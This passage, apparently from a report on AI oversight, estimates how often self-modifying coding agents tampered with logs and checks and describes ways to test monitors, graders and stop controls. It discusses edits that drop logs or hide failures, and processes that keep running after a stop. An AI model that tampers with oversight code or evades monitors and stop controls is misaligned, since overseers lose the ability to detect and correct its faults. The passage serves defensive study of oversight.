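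These rates are much less certain than they look, because Luna sometimes flags harmless edits and a single change can contain many edits. If each harmless edit has an independent 6.3% chance of being flagged, a change with 15 harmless edits has a 62% chance of at least one false alarm. False alarms could therefore produce almost the same rate as the Darwin Gödel Machine's without any tampering.

The average number of findings allows a rough correction. If a change contains T tampered edits and B harmless ones, Luna should report about

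0.749 × T + 0.063 × B

findings. The table solves this for T, using the averages from the audit and different assumptions about B.

| Harmless edits per change (assumed) | Estimated tampered edits per change, Darwin Gödel Machine | Estimated tampered edits per change, Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 15 | 0.3 | 0 |

False alarms also build up along a lineage. If each of the best agent's ten ancestors added five harmless edits that stayed in the code, the agent would have about three false findings, close to the 3.5 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

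Luna's error rates may differ on real changes. The harmless edits in the test were deliberately similar to tampering, so Luna may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary edits, in which case more of its findings are real. But GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the tampered edits to break a specific obligation, and real ones may be more ambiguous. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of Luna's findings by hand. It would also be useful to run Luna on many real changes that people had already judged clean and count its findings.

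The word "tampering" can also mislead, since the labels don't depend on what the model intended or whether the change helped the variant. An edit that accidentally drops part of a log counts the same as one that deliberately hides a failure. This may explain why Sakana AI, after reviewing the changes in its own experiments, found that they focused solely on improving coding ability, since an edit meant to improve coding can still damage a record. The audit is therefore poor evidence of how often agents deliberately interfere with oversight, though it is relevant to how often oversight code goes wrong.

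Not every finding means that a reported score is false. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents cannot change the benchmark or the archive, so the findings there probably concern mostly the agents' own logs and checks. These logs and checks still matter for control, because inspection and diagnosis both rely on the logs.

### Testing the instruments

People can check whether oversight works by giving it a case with a known answer. Redwood Research suggests taking a sample of training attempts, changing only the written reasoning, and scoring the attempts again. If the scores change by more than they do when the same attempt is scored twice, the scoring code can probably read the reasoning. People can run this test without knowing how the error got into the code.

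Testers can check a monitor in a similar way, by planting known violations among its ordinary inputs. If a working monitor catches 90% of them, 20 planted cases are more than enough to reveal that it has stopped working altogether. Partial damage takes more cases to detect. Testers would need about 200 planted cases before the change and another 200 after it to have an 80% chance of noticing, at the usual significance level, that the detection rate has fallen from 90% to 80%.

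Planted cases lose their value if a system learns from them, because it can then get good at those cases without becoming safer. Anthropic therefore avoids training directly against its monitors and audits. When one of them reveals a problem, the company builds a separate, simpler test for it, uses that test to develop a fix, and trains on data separate from both. The company can then use the original monitor to check whether the fix works outside the material used to develop it. This protection is incomplete because people still base their decisions about what to change partly on the monitors' findings.

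The operator needs to test the stop control regularly, preferably during ordinary work. Each test should confirm, without relying on the system's own log, that every process has ended, including helper agents on other machines. For a self-modifying system, the operator would have to repeat these tests after any change that could affect the monitor, the log or the stop control. In the earlier example, a single planted test run that lasts six minutes and contains a known failure would reveal the fault in the new code, but somebody would first have to think of trying a slow run.
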